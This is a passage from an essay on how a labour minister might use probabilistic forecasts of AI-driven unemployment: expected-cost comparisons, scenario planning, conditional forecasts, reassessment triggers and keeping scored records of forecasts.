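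| Choice | 1% chance | 5% chance | 15% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 100 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Small plan | 240 | 400 | 800 |
| Large programme | 2,010 | 2,050 | 2,150 |

If the chance of mass unemployment is 5 percent, the small plan is the cheapest choice, even though the ministry will probably never need it. The plan is worth buying if that chance is above about 3 percent. The large programme is better than the small plan only above 60 percent, so it would be a poor choice anywhere in the analyst's range.

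The correct probability depends on which policy the minister is funding. A faster benefits system would help in any deep recession, so the relevant figure is the 13 percent for all causes, which strengthens the case for funding it. For retraining designed for accountants who lose their jobs to AI, the relevant figure is the 5 percent. The base rate of unemployment from all causes can't show whether Amodei is right, but it is close to what the minister needs to plan the benefits system.

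### The RAND review's advice

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments use AI forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, instead of planning around a single date. Military planners already prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. A labour minister could ask officials what they would do if half the country's junior accountants lost their jobs in a year, then check whether the ministry has the staff and legal powers to do it.

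Scenarios without probabilities are useful because economic forecasts are among the least reliable signals about AI, according to Sarma and colleagues. But the minister can't use such scenarios to decide how much to spend, and frightening ones are easy to write. The expected-cost table needs at least a rough range of probabilities.

They also recommend conditional questions, because an official who knows that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening still doesn't know whether a particular policy would change that chance. In an example from Karger and colleagues, economists expected that if AI progress was rapid, a retraining programme would raise the share of US adults working or looking for work by one percentage point in 2030, or about 2.8 million people. They expected a universal basic income to lower it by two points.

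These are opinions about policies that nobody has tried under such conditions, but there is some past evidence for retraining. Karger and colleagues cite Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), who studied a US programme for workers who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. The programme shortened unemployment by more than three months on average and raised total earnings by over $18,000. The effect could be smaller if AI were also taking over the jobs people were retraining for.

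Sarma and colleagues also advise governments to decide in advance what evidence would prompt a reassessment. They suggest, for example, reconsidering long timelines if AI can complete several-week software projects on its own, or if it automates more than half of AI research. In their view, security rules should respond to what AI can do, because a dangerous ability matters before anyone sells it, while labour policy can mostly respond to what happens to jobs and wages.

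Later in the review, they warn against letting such thresholds trigger policy automatically. AI has already passed several milestones that once seemed remarkable, and governments changed little in response. People also argue about what a milestone means once AI reaches it. A sensible compromise is to make a new assessment automatic but leave the policy response open. For example, the minister could promise to publish an assessment within 60 days if employment of people under 25 in accountancy falls by 10 percent in a year while other youth employment holds steady.

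### Acting before the evidence is complete

Multiplying a possible loss by its probability can justify almost any policy if the analyst assumes a large enough loss. By Narayanan and Kapoor's standard of public justification, a 5 percent estimate built from judgments is a weak basis for banning firms from automating jobs. Sarma and colleagues add that rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors and discourage useful research. Officials may overlook the inventions that a rule prevented because nobody can count them.

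Waiting is also risky, because governments need years to pass laws on unemployment insurance and build up retraining programmes. Sarma and colleagues think labour policy can generally respond to observed effects, but they warn that if AI automates office work quickly, a government that waits for job losses will be too late to protect the first people affected. Small effects also take years to become detectable in economic data, which adds to the delay.

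Each objection is convincing for different policies. A benefits system takes a long time to build, restricts nobody and is useful in any recession, so the minister can start building one on weak evidence. A ban on automation imposes large costs on particular firms and their customers, so it should require much better evidence. A tax on AI revenue should require stronger evidence than the benefits system but weaker evidence than the ban.

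Parliament could also pass a law that takes effect only if unemployment crosses a stated level. US states already extend unemployment benefits this way. People can debate the rule before an emergency, and nobody pays for it unless the problem appears. It would still fail if the chosen statistic didn't reflect the damage, which is another reason to include employment as well as unemployment.

### Keeping a record

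A forecast is useful for judging an analyst only if its terms stay fixed. A published bet is one way to fix them. In *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$ that the unemployment rate*, Grilo (2025) bet that US unemployment in 2027 would be below 8 percent, staking $2,000 against Manheim's $1,000. Grilo calculated that the bet was worthwhile if his chance of winning was above two-thirds, which means Manheim needed a chance above one-third. The stakes therefore show roughly how far apart their estimates were, although people also make public bets for attention or to support a cause.

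An official doesn't need to bet on forecasts if they publish a list giving each forecast's date, exact question, probability and main reasons, and the source that will settle it. The list should keep the original version of any forecast the analyst changes, along with every miss.

Warnings need particular care because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, forecasts can change what they predict. If Amodei's warning led governments to prevent mass unemployment, low unemployment in 2030 wouldn't show that he had been wrong. An analyst who means "unless the government acts" should write that condition into the forecast and say what would count as acting, because otherwise the analyst can claim to have been right whatever happens.

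Readers will learn very little about the analyst's skill from the 5 percent forecast. Its Brier penalty will be 0.0025 if the event doesn't happen and 0.9025 if it does. So the analyst should also forecast outcomes that will be known sooner, such as whether unemployment exceeds 5 percent in any month of 2027, or whether a particular accountancy firm hires fewer graduates.

For each question, the list should include the plain base rate as well as the final estimate. After fifty or a hundred questions, the analyst can compare the Brier scores of the base rates and the final estimates. If the base rates did better, the analyst's adjustments were making the forecasts worse. A ministry could also measure the average error in its past estimates and correct new ones for it, as the British Treasury does with its uplifts for building costs.
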